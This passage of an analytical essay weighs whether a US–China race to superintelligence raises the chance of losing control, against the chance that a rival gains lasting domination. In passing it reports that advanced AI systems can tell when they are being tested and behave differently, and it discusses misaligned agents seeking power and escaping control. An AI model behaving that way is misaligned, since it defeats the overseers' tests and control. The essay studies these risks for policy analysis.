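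Competition can also move people and computing power away from safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but it reportedly broke that promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI was competing with other companies and may have had other reasons for these decisions, so this is only weak evidence about a race between countries. A government programme might have enough money to give safety researchers more in total even if their share were smaller, but they would still have less time to use it.

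Racing may also leave a developer unable to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the researcher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable system a developer could handle safely with the most capable one it has built. Safety research raises the safe level, ordinary AI research raises the actual level, and tests estimate the gap between them. When the actual level is about to pass the safe level, the developer has to hold back. If competition makes that impossible, the tests are of little use, because the developer will go ahead whatever the results. Methods for containing untrustworthy systems also depend on the developer being able to stop, since they work only up to a certain level of capability.

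Secrecy can raise or lower the risk of losing control. Racing countries hide their research so that rivals can't copy it, but this also keeps outside scientists from finding mistakes and the public from debating the risks. Some secrecy lowers the risk, because a careless group that steals a powerful model could lose control of it however cautious its builders were. A country could try to guard the model closely while publishing its safety research, although the two are not always easy to separate.

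A race also makes it harder for rivals to help each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share solutions to alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such exchanges become harder as countries grow more suspicious of each other. Without these exchanges, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful developer. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and if several can build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first.

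These arguments give good reasons to think that racing raises p, but they don't show by how much. The effects also overlap, so nobody could add them up even with a number for each. Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers in the 2023 survey broadly agreed that safety research deserved more priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the rival would race anyway. If China were certain to race, much of the secrecy and mistrust would exist whether or not America raced, and American restraint would remove only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race in that case. They think it is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

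### The argument that a lead buys safety

Some supporters of racing accept that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and think this makes a lead more important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when a careful developer might need to delay for six months or switch much of its computing power to alignment. Only a country well ahead could do either without being overtaken.

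Aschenbrenner thinks that if America led China by only two months, fear of China would drive it straight through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, America could use some of that time to work on safety and still finish first.

He doesn't expect a treaty to provide the same protection. If a lead of a few months could bring permanent superiority, each side would be tempted to break the agreement in secret and would know that the other was too. He wants America to secure its lead first and offer a deal once its victory is clear. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

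Part of this argument is hard to dispute. A country needs a lead to stop by itself without letting its rival pass, and a long lead is enough. The argument is also right that the last stretch of development may be the best time for safety work.

But a country can increase its lead either by going faster or by making it harder for its rival to catch up, so an argument for having a lead isn't always an argument for racing. Aschenbrenner's most urgent advice is to protect American AI companies from Chinese spies, and he praises restrictions on chip exports. Neither requires American developers to spend less time on safety. He also wants America to build enormous computing clusters quickly, which would speed up development and so carry the risks of racing.

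A lead gained by neglecting safety is worth much less. If a country gets six months ahead by skipping safety work and later stops for six months to do that work, it loses the lead. It gains only if it can do the work better with the systems it has by then.

### What safety would cost the leader

Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that America can already take substantial safety measures without losing the race. He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one to two years. He then calculates how much safety rules would shorten that lead.

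Alexander is mostly considering rules in bills from California and New York. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their systems could help cause mass deaths. He guesses that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion that training OpenAI's future GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for future rules on outside audits and on tracking the location of chips. Together, these costs would reduce America's advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

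Those figures can be converted roughly into time by assuming that each tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and that smaller advantages are worth less, in proportion to their logarithm. The table compares Alexander's safety rules with some larger changes.

| Choice | Remaining advantage in computing power | Lead given up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules adding 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
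| Safety rules adding 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Using half of America's computing power for alignment | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Stopping for six months | Not applicable | 6 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection that Alexander takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips, which would do far more to shrink the American lead. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has since loosened its restrictions, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The tenfold advantage may therefore no longer hold.

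Alexander also thinks safety rules could help America compete. The California law requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and the security measures that keep an AI system from escaping also help keep spies out. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. And a modest rule now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

His estimate is convincing for the rules he covers. Even if the delay were five times as long as he estimates, those rules would use up weeks of a lead that lasts a year or more. A politician who opposes them for fear of losing to China needs a different argument or a much higher estimate of the delay.

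However, these rules mostly require companies to test their systems and report the results, which lowers p only if someone acts on the findings. The measures that might lower p substantially, such as stopping for six months, use up at least thirty times as much lead. Training costs are also a poor measure of delay, because a project that has to wait a month for safety tests loses a month even if the tests cost little. Alexander concedes that much stricter rules could one day slow America substantially, and that the worry about China would be more relevant if this happened after China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

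### Whether a leader would stop

Safety rules that slow development only slightly barely affect the race, so the case for racing as a route to safety depends on measures that slow it substantially. To use them, a country has to build a lead and then be willing to give some of it up.

The worked example can show how likely the leading country must be to stop for racing to be the better choice. Suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of losing control if the country stops to work on safety and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and that its lead is long enough for it to stop and still finish first. A one-in-three chance of stopping gives the 30% used earlier. With v at 0.5, racing has the higher expected value if the chance of stopping is above about 20%. With v at 0.8, the chance has to be above about 45%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that anyone who makes this argument is also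 predicting how a government or company will behave under pressure.

A leader in the race would have a strong reason to stop, because a loss of control would harm it too. Some developers also say they want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for slower progress because the agents' attack and the prospect of self-improving AI had made him more concerned. Smith reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed.

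But Amodei was proposing a coordinated slowdown, which would let every participant keep its position, whereas a leader that uses up its lead slows down while its rival continues. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving thinks the companies exaggerate their need for coordination and could stop on their own. Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, understanding the danger isn't enough to make a leader stop.

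The leader may also not know how much lead it has. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles or planes. If American officials believe their lead is between three months and two years, stopping for six months could look like surrender. They would also have to consider theft. Aschenbrenner himself thought that poor security made it easy for China to steal American companies' secrets, and a country cannot safely slow down if spies can erase its lead.

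He thinks a treaty would fail because a lead of mere months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. But he also wants America to give up months of its lead for safety during that same period. A country with a two-year lead might still do so, since it would have 18 months left. With a shorter lead, the fear that makes him distrust treaties would also discourage America from stopping.

Officials would probably have to make the decision without clear evidence. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a dangerous system might pass its tests. The officials might also have spent years telling the public that coming second would be a disaster. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration, while seeking "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether superintelligence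 would be aligned.

A government could make stopping more likely by deciding beforehand which test results would require it, how long the stop would last, and who could overrule it. Aschenbrenner's example gives a possible length for the delay but doesn't specify which results would trigger it. Without a trigger set beforehand, people who support racing because they expect it to leave time for safety are relying on whoever is ahead to stop when stopping seems most dangerous.

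## How likely a rival's lead is to become lasting domination

The case for racing also depends on what would happen if the rival won. A rival's work on AI ends in lasting domination only if six things happen. The rival has to try to build superintelligence, build it first, and keep control of it. The rival then has to gain a decisive advantage, use it to dominate others, and make that domination last.

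Warnings about a rival's lead often skip some of these steps. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. He argued that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and, if they avoided it, would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that debaters would call this an incomplete chain. Amodei mentions control and military advantage but doesn't explain how a lead in AI would produce such a large advantage, why China would use it, or how long the resulting domination would last.

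### Whether China is trying

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence.

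Chinese policy documents support this view, according to Transformer. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread the technology through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state-led attempt would probably require. But Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent.

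Spending supports the same conclusion. In 2025 private investors put about $286 billion into AI in America and about $12 billion in China. Adding $56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government funding, brings China's total to only about a quarter of American private investment. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing refused them to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to build superintelligence within a few years would probably have accepted them. But a government expecting a longer contest might refuse them to end its dependence on American suppliers, so the refusal is stronger evidence about Beijing's timetable than about its aims.

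All this is good evidence that Beijing is not openly racing, but weaker evidence that nobody in China is trying to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. American companies are racing even though their government has not centralised computing power either. China has also aimed since 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

A secret state programme is possible too. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that outsiders can observe the construction and energy use of large computing clusters, but would find it much harder to tell what a cluster was for. Still, American claims about hidden Chinese programmes deserve some suspicion. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China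 had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

China's intentions could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if they come to believe that America is racing, so the probability of this first step depends partly on what America does.

### Building it first and keeping control

Astral Codex Ten's estimate of a tenfold American advantage in computing power dates from 2025, when the advantage was still growing. The post also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued at its usual rate. In September 2026 Bauschard reported that America had more than ten times as many data centres as China. That is a cruder measure, because sources define data centres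 differently and a count ignores their size.

The gap between American and Chinese models was smaller. Alexander described China's strategy in 2025 as "fast follow", meaning that China would accept models one to two years behind America's, spend about ten years catching up in chip production, and try to get ahead in using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to accept being a year or two behind. If Alexander is right about the strategy, Beijing does not expect to build superintelligence first and is not very worried about coming second.

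China could still finish first in several ways. Superintelligence might take long enough for China to solve its chip shortage, or spies might steal an American model at the decisive moment. America might also sell China the chips it lacks. Or America's current reliance on ever more computing power might turn out to be the wrong approach. Transformer reports that the prominent Chinese scientists Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao think true AGI will have to interact with the physical world. If they are right, America's computing power would matter less and China's strength in robotics would matter more.

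A Chinese lead in some other part of AI would not complete this step. Bauschard notes that one country could have the best model for solving mathematics problems while the other used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Journalists could truthfully report that China was ahead in AI while America was closer to superintelligence.

The rival must then keep control of its superintelligence. A country that came from behind would probably have hurried, and haste raises the risk of losing control in China for the same reasons as in America. So China would be least likely to keep control if it had won by neglecting safety.

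### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

Superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage by producing what Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls a "wonder weapon". Such a weapon could break through cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and outperform any force sent against it. The article quotes a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Superintelligence might also speed up science and industry so much that its owner outgrew every other country.

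Fearon makes the opposing case in his chapter of the Perry World House volume, arguing that nuclear weapons made the size of a country's army and economy much less important to its survival. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but invading it would be extremely dangerous because it could destroy cities in return. America has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own. On this view, faster economic growth through AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

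To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A successful first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the chance of success. The opponent could add to the difficulty by using decoys or by moving weapons along randomly chosen routes, which no amount of intelligence could predict before they were chosen.

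Cyberattacks might disable the weapons without destroying them, but Fearon thinks the effect would probably be temporary. Countries could also disconnect more of their nuclear systems from outside networks.

A missile shield would face similar problems. Opponents could overwhelm it with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or bypass it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

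Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. But he objects to crediting superintelligence with a new power whenever someone thinks of a defence. He reasons that if it could do anything physically possible, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. People guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat any list of countermeasures as complete, but it doesn't make a decisive advantage likely. Fearon's best arguments also rest on limits that apply to any intelligence, such as missing information and the time it takes to build things.

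His argument is weakest on timing, because many of his countermeasures don't exist yet and a defender might have only months to build them. The attacker would also have to turn its ideas into working sensors, interceptors and weapons, while the defender would already have submarines at sea. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power is therefore most plausible if an intelligence explosion quickly spreads from software to factories. Someone who expects a slower transition should give this step a much lower probability.

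Espionage could also erode a rival's lead. Alexander wrote in 2025 that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or were stolen by it. But the best-known thefts have been from American companies, and it is less clear that America could steal from a closely guarded Chinese project. A stolen model needs a lot of computing power to run, and during an intelligence explosion it might be out of date within weeks. Espionage is more likely to prevent a two-year lead than a two-month one, so it offers the least protection if a short lead is enough for lasting domination.

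Even if deterrence held, it would protect some countries better than others, because most have no nuclear weapons of their own. Fearon expects better targeting and cyberattacks to help a country take territory from these states, and he says China might use AI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A rival could therefore dominate a large part of the world without being able to conquer America. This would fall short of a decisive advantage as defined here, but it would be little better for people in the conquered countries.

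### From advantage to lasting rule

A country with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. But this is only one case, and America had few bombs at the time, so it may not have been able to dominate a country as large as the Soviet Union. A country with superintelligence might also fear that others would soon catch up, and so have a reason to act while it could.

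If the rival did come to dominate others, its regime would have to avoid the fate of earlier ones. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union outlived its founders but fell apart after a leader who wanted reform took over. The economist Bryan Caplan, who also wrote the chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on this problem, argues in a post on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime needs new leaders as committed as the old ones to survive. As long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which weakens their commitment, or fall behind them. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps with succession and any move towards world government.

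Advanced AI could help with succession. An AI system doesn't age, and engineers can make exact copies and check them against each other for errors. In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime could use such systems to preserve its founders' goals in great detail. If later officials disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could consult a stored copy of an AI that understood the founders' intentions. Keeping copies in many places would protect the goals from accidents and sabotage. The paper argues that an institution built this way could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

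AI could also remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, and regimes often fall when these people stop obeying. Loyal AI systems could do their jobs and watch everyone else. A decisive advantage would end the threat from foreign enemies and leave no freer country as an example for future leaders.

These arguments show that lasting rule would be possible, but fall well short of showing that it would be likely. The AI systems would have to remain aligned for centuries, through changes that nobody could test for in advance. If their goals slowly drifted, the result would be a delayed loss of control. The regime would also be vulnerable in its early years, before machines had replaced the people it relied on, and its leaders might disagree about what to preserve. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges lock-in not particularly likely,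 because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance at home and abroad.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his own estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He called the figure a guess, and it covers governments of any origin. It predates the AI systems that now make machine rule easier to imagine, so someone who accepts his reasoning about succession might well choose a higher figure today.

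Trying to prevent catastrophe could increase the risk of lasting domination. Caplan warns that people who want a world government to deal with global dangers could help bring about tyranny, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about international bodies with strong monitoring and enforcement powers. A policy of restraint that relied on such a body would carry some risk of lock-in too.

### Multiplying the steps

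The figures in the following table are illustrative, not estimates. They assume that the rival is already pursuing superintelligence and that each of the other five steps has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Rival builds superintelligence first | 70% | 70% |
| Rival keeps control | 70% | 49% |
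| Rival gains a decisive advantage | 70% | 34% |
| Rival uses it to dominate | 70% | 24% |
| Domination lasts | 70% | 17% |

Each of the five steps is more likely than not, but the chance that all five happen is only about 17%. If there is an even chance that the rival tries at all, that falls to about 8%.

The last three steps alone give about 34%. In the earlier example in which domination was worth 0.2 and milder outcomes 0.9, restraint was better if a rival that kept control had less than about a 35% chance of dominating. If the 0.2 applies only to lasting domination, racing and restraint are almost equally good under these estimates.

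Multiplying can give too low an answer when people judge each step separately, because the steps may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that China is much more capable and determined than outsiders believe. If it is, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Any single step then has a 70% chance, and multiplying the five together gives about 17%. The chance that all five succeed is actually about 40%.

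The solution is to estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. In this example the estimates should rise from 70% for the first step to about 93% for the last, since each success is more evidence that China is as formidable as people feared. Multiplying all the estimates gives the correct 40%.

Some connections between the steps lower the overall probability instead. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a jump large enough to bring a decisive advantage would also be harder to control, anyone who assigns a high probability both to the rival making that jump and to it keeping control has to explain how it would do so.

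The chain also measures only the worst result. In the table, the rival keeps control 49% of the time and establishes lasting domination 17% of the time. The remaining 32% might include a tyranny that collapses after a generation, the conquest of a few neighbours, or a powerful country that mostly leaves others alone. IAPS counts China as almost totally disempowered if its ruling party loses power or the country merely stops being a great power. By a similar standard, America could suffer a severe defeat without living under foreign rule. A low probability of lasting domination is therefore no reason to ignore the harm a rival could do without achieving it.

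### The same scrutiny for loss of control

Someone who breaks the fear of a rival into steps should do the same for the fear of losing control. Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary that Stephen McAleese re-edited. Each estimate below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

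| What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that can plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
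| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Assuming the first two steps have happened, so that people are already trying to build such systems, raises this to about 10%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

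Carlsmith's critics made the same complaint about multiplication that applies to the rival's chain. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a three-step version of the argument. He gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and suspected that even this was too low. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from real disagreement about AI. Dividing the argument into steps shows where people disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement.

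Carlsmith asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks this framing may push estimates down, and that people should also ask what must happen for humanity to reach a safe position. If safety needed five things to go right and each had a 70% chance, the chance of safety would be only 17%. The same reasoning applies to the steps from a rival's lead to lasting domination, since staying free of domination might also require many things to go right.

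Replying in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that long chains of steps can mislead. But he points out that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument in fewer steps, both for and against the conclusion.

Loss of control has therefore received at least as much of this scrutiny as rival control, which people often assert in a single sentence. The closest parallel is the IAPS paper, which collects the strongest reasons for and against each premise behind the claim that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it.

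A fair comparison breaks both risks into equally detailed steps. Suppose whoever builds superintelligence has a 30% chance of losing control, as in the 70% illustration, and that America builds it if the rival doesn't. The total chance of losing control is then 30%, nearly twice the 17% chance of lasting rival domination. But the 30% might be the chance of building a misaligned system, which people could still catch and correct. If Carlsmith's figures of 65% and 40% apply to the steps between misalignment and a permanent loss of power, the chance of losing control falls to about 8%. The rival would then keep control more often, which would raise the chance of its lasting domination to about 22%.

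## How bad rival control is compared with loss of control

People who agree on what rival control would be like can still disagree about v, because v also depends on what they value and what they expect from the alternatives.

Write O for the value of one's own side directing superintelligence, R for the value of rival control, and L for the value of losing control, all in the same units. Then:

v = (R − L) ÷ (O − L)

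With O at 100, R at 30 and L at 0, v is 0.3. A person would get a lower v if they thought worse of the rival, expected more from their own side, or expected less harm from an escaped superintelligence.

| View of rival control | Rough v | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost as bad as extinction | Near 0 | The tyranny never ends, and life under it is worth little |
| Comfortable but stagnant | Low, unless one's own side would stagnate too | People live fairly well, but moral progress stops |
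| Far better than losing control | Near 1 | Any human ruler preserves most of what matters |
| Worse than losing control | Below 0 | The ruler causes suffering that an indifferent AI would not |

### Tyranny without end

80,000 Hours argues that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, because future generations lose the chance of a good future in both cases. This argument depends on the view that most of the harm of extinction is the loss of good future lives. On that view, a regime that prevents those lives forever does much of the same harm, even though its subjects survive.

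But v is near 0 only if the lives people do lead under the regime are worth very little. North Korea is the obvious example. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a report on political and religious movements that combine absolute certainty with hatred of outsiders, describes it as a country of 26 million people where nearly half are malnourished and the state runs camps that use torture and forced labour. South Koreans are more than 20 times wealthier than North Koreans.

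Some of that misery comes from poverty, which a regime with superintelligence could end at little cost. People would then stay miserable only if its rulers were cruel or neglectful. The rulers might be, but someone who sets v near 0 is predicting that they would be and that nobody would ever replace them.

Caplan asks on Econlib whether the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes ended quickly because such regimes always do, or because of luck. If they always do, he thinks totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk. If it was luck, the historical record gives less reason to expect that a future totalitarian regime would also end quickly.

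### A comfortable future that stops improving

An essay on the EA Forum is less bleak about daily life in a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its author supports America in the AI race but tentatively expects that the average person would live fairly well under the CCP. He or she takes a mostly utilitarian view, judging a future by the wellbeing of those who live in it.

One reason for this optimism is that a secure regime might repress less. Governments police speech largely because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that superintelligence had made rebellion hopeless, officials might tolerate protest and dissent, and use tiny drones to disable anyone who turned violent. Superintelligence might also make central planning efficient enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to a huge famine.

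The essay accepts that China persecutes Tibetans and Uyghurs, but gives this little weight in judging the far future because it expects nearly all of the trillions of people who might live then to be culturally Han Chinese. This is its least convincing step, since it uses a result of persecution as a reason to discount persecution. Minorities would make up a tiny share of that future population partly because the regime had forcibly assimilated them or left them out when it settled space.

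The author also concedes that free speech adds less to a good life if it can't change anything, and that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly entrenched. There are partial exceptions. Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died.

In both cases, though, repression eased after a ruler's death. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that extreme life extension or a computer emulation of a dictator's brain could let one person rule indefinitely. Superintelligence would then make repression less necessary, but it would also remove the ruler's death, one of the main occasions when regimes have given repression up.

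The author's greater worry is that moral progress would stop. In recent centuries, people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The author thinks most of these changes began in the West and doubts that a handful of party leaders would allow the open debate needed to continue them. The author blames the CCP's system rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and has become liberal and democratic.

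The evidence for this is mostly the author's impression of intellectual history. The author also cites figures for charitable giving (0.03% of GDP in China and 1.44% in America) but gives them little weight because the two economies and cultures are so different.

A regime could stop moral progress without being fanatical. A doctoral student in sociology, commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argues that long-term risks often come from ways of reasoning that people gradually accept as neutral or universal. A mild government that never heard a good objection to its values could waste as much of the future as a harsh one.

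The author thinks an excellent future could be astronomically better than a pretty good one. That alone doesn't put v near 0, because one's own side might also fall far short of the best possible future, as MacAskill expects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an excellent future is worth 1,000, a comfortable but stagnant one 10, and losing control 0.

| Chance that own side reaches the excellent future | Chance that rival does | v |
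|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.55 |

A person who fears stagnation therefore needs to believe that their own side is many times more likely than the rival to avoid it.

### Why almost any human ruler might be better

The case for a v near 1 is that a human ruler, however bad, would probably keep humanity alive. Tom Davidson, a researcher who leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI one, conceded part of this in the first version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He wrote that an AI's values might be so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile, and that this was less likely with a human.

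One commenter on the LessWrong version went further, arguing that most human desires, apart from physical ones, are about other people. A dictator might want love or want everyone to cower in fear, but both require other people to exist. A misaligned AI might not want anything from people, and many of its possible goals would lead to human extinction as a side effect.

Another commenter suggested that dictators seldom have strong preferences about distant galaxies, so if humanity spread through the universe, people near the dictator might suffer while most people elsewhere lived well. A third preferred Stalin to "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, because Stalin had to sleep, could be physically harmed, and would eventually die and leave power to people who might be kinder.

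Others replied that superintelligence could remove these limits. A ruler with superintelligence might live forever, protected by perfect security, and might use up the energy of distant galaxies to prolong their own life. Past conquerors also needed soldiers and workers. One commenter thought Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines. A ruler who wanted company might prefer AI companions to people.

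These replies show that human biology offers little protection once a ruler has superintelligence, but they are less persuasive about rulers' motives. Most rulers have wanted subjects, even when they treated them terribly, and there is no sign that the leaders of today's main AI powers want a world without other people. This is a good reason to set v well above 0 if losing control would probably mean extinction.

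Setting v near 1 also requires assuming that the difference between the two human victories is tiny compared with the difference between either victory and losing control. Someone who believes this should accept very little extra risk of losing control to win.

### Cruelty and deliberate suffering

An AI that needed the matter in people's bodies for something else would kill them, ending their suffering, while a cruel ruler might keep them alive. One commenter on Davidson's note observed that making people suffer doesn't help achieve most goals, so most misaligned AIs would have no lasting reason to do it.

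Some humans want others to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe it is morally good for wrongdoers to suffer. Fanatics might be more dangerous because they can count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. It also argues that torture in the Nazi camps and the Soviet Gulag often went beyond what was useful for deterring opponents or extracting information, which suggests some torturers valued punishment for its own sake. With an aligned superintelligence, people like this could inflict far more suffering and perhaps never have to stop. Even a regime that controlled only 1% of the universe could cause enormous suffering.

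How much suffering would make v negative depends partly on how much weight a person gives suffering compared with happiness. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Baumann credits Althaus with distinguishing this weight, the "N-ratio", from the "E-ratio", which describes how much suffering and happiness the person expects the future to contain.

Two people can expect the same outcomes and still disagree about v because they weigh suffering differently. Suppose both expect a rival's victory to produce 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, their own side's victory to produce 100 and 2, and loss of control to produce neither. The first person weighs happiness and suffering equally, and so values the rival's victory at 80 and their own side's at 98, which makes v 80/98, or about 0.82. The second gives suffering ten times as much weight, and so values them at −10 and 80,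 which makes v about −0.13.

The argument from cruelty applies less clearly to China than to some weaker countries. The report on fanaticism identifies only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 0.5% of the world's GDP, so the regimes most likely to make v negative are among the least likely to build superintelligence first. The report describes the CCP as authoritarian but pragmatic, and gives a rough guess that 5–25% of its members are true believers. However, a single leader with superintelligence might not need a party that shared their beliefs.

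A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that ideology explains most atrocities and blames imbalances of power instead. The Mongols, for instance, could devastate other societies because they had found a very effective way of fighting. If this is right, a pragmatic regime with a decisive advantage could also commit atrocities. But it would have no practical reason to torture people forever once its conquest was complete, so an imbalance of power is a better reason to lower v towards 0 than to put it far below 0.

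### The survey on eternal punishment

The report on fanaticism also used a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to estimate how many people support extreme punishment. The researchers kept 1,084 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or seriously contradicted themselves.

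One statement in the survey was that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were that there should be a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create one. The researchers counted people as consistent supporters only if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and separately said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

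For the statement about hell, consistent support was 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In a discussion of the essay on the CCP, one of the researchers gave ranges across statements like these of about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States, the two leading AI powers. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, so religious belief alone can't explain the results.

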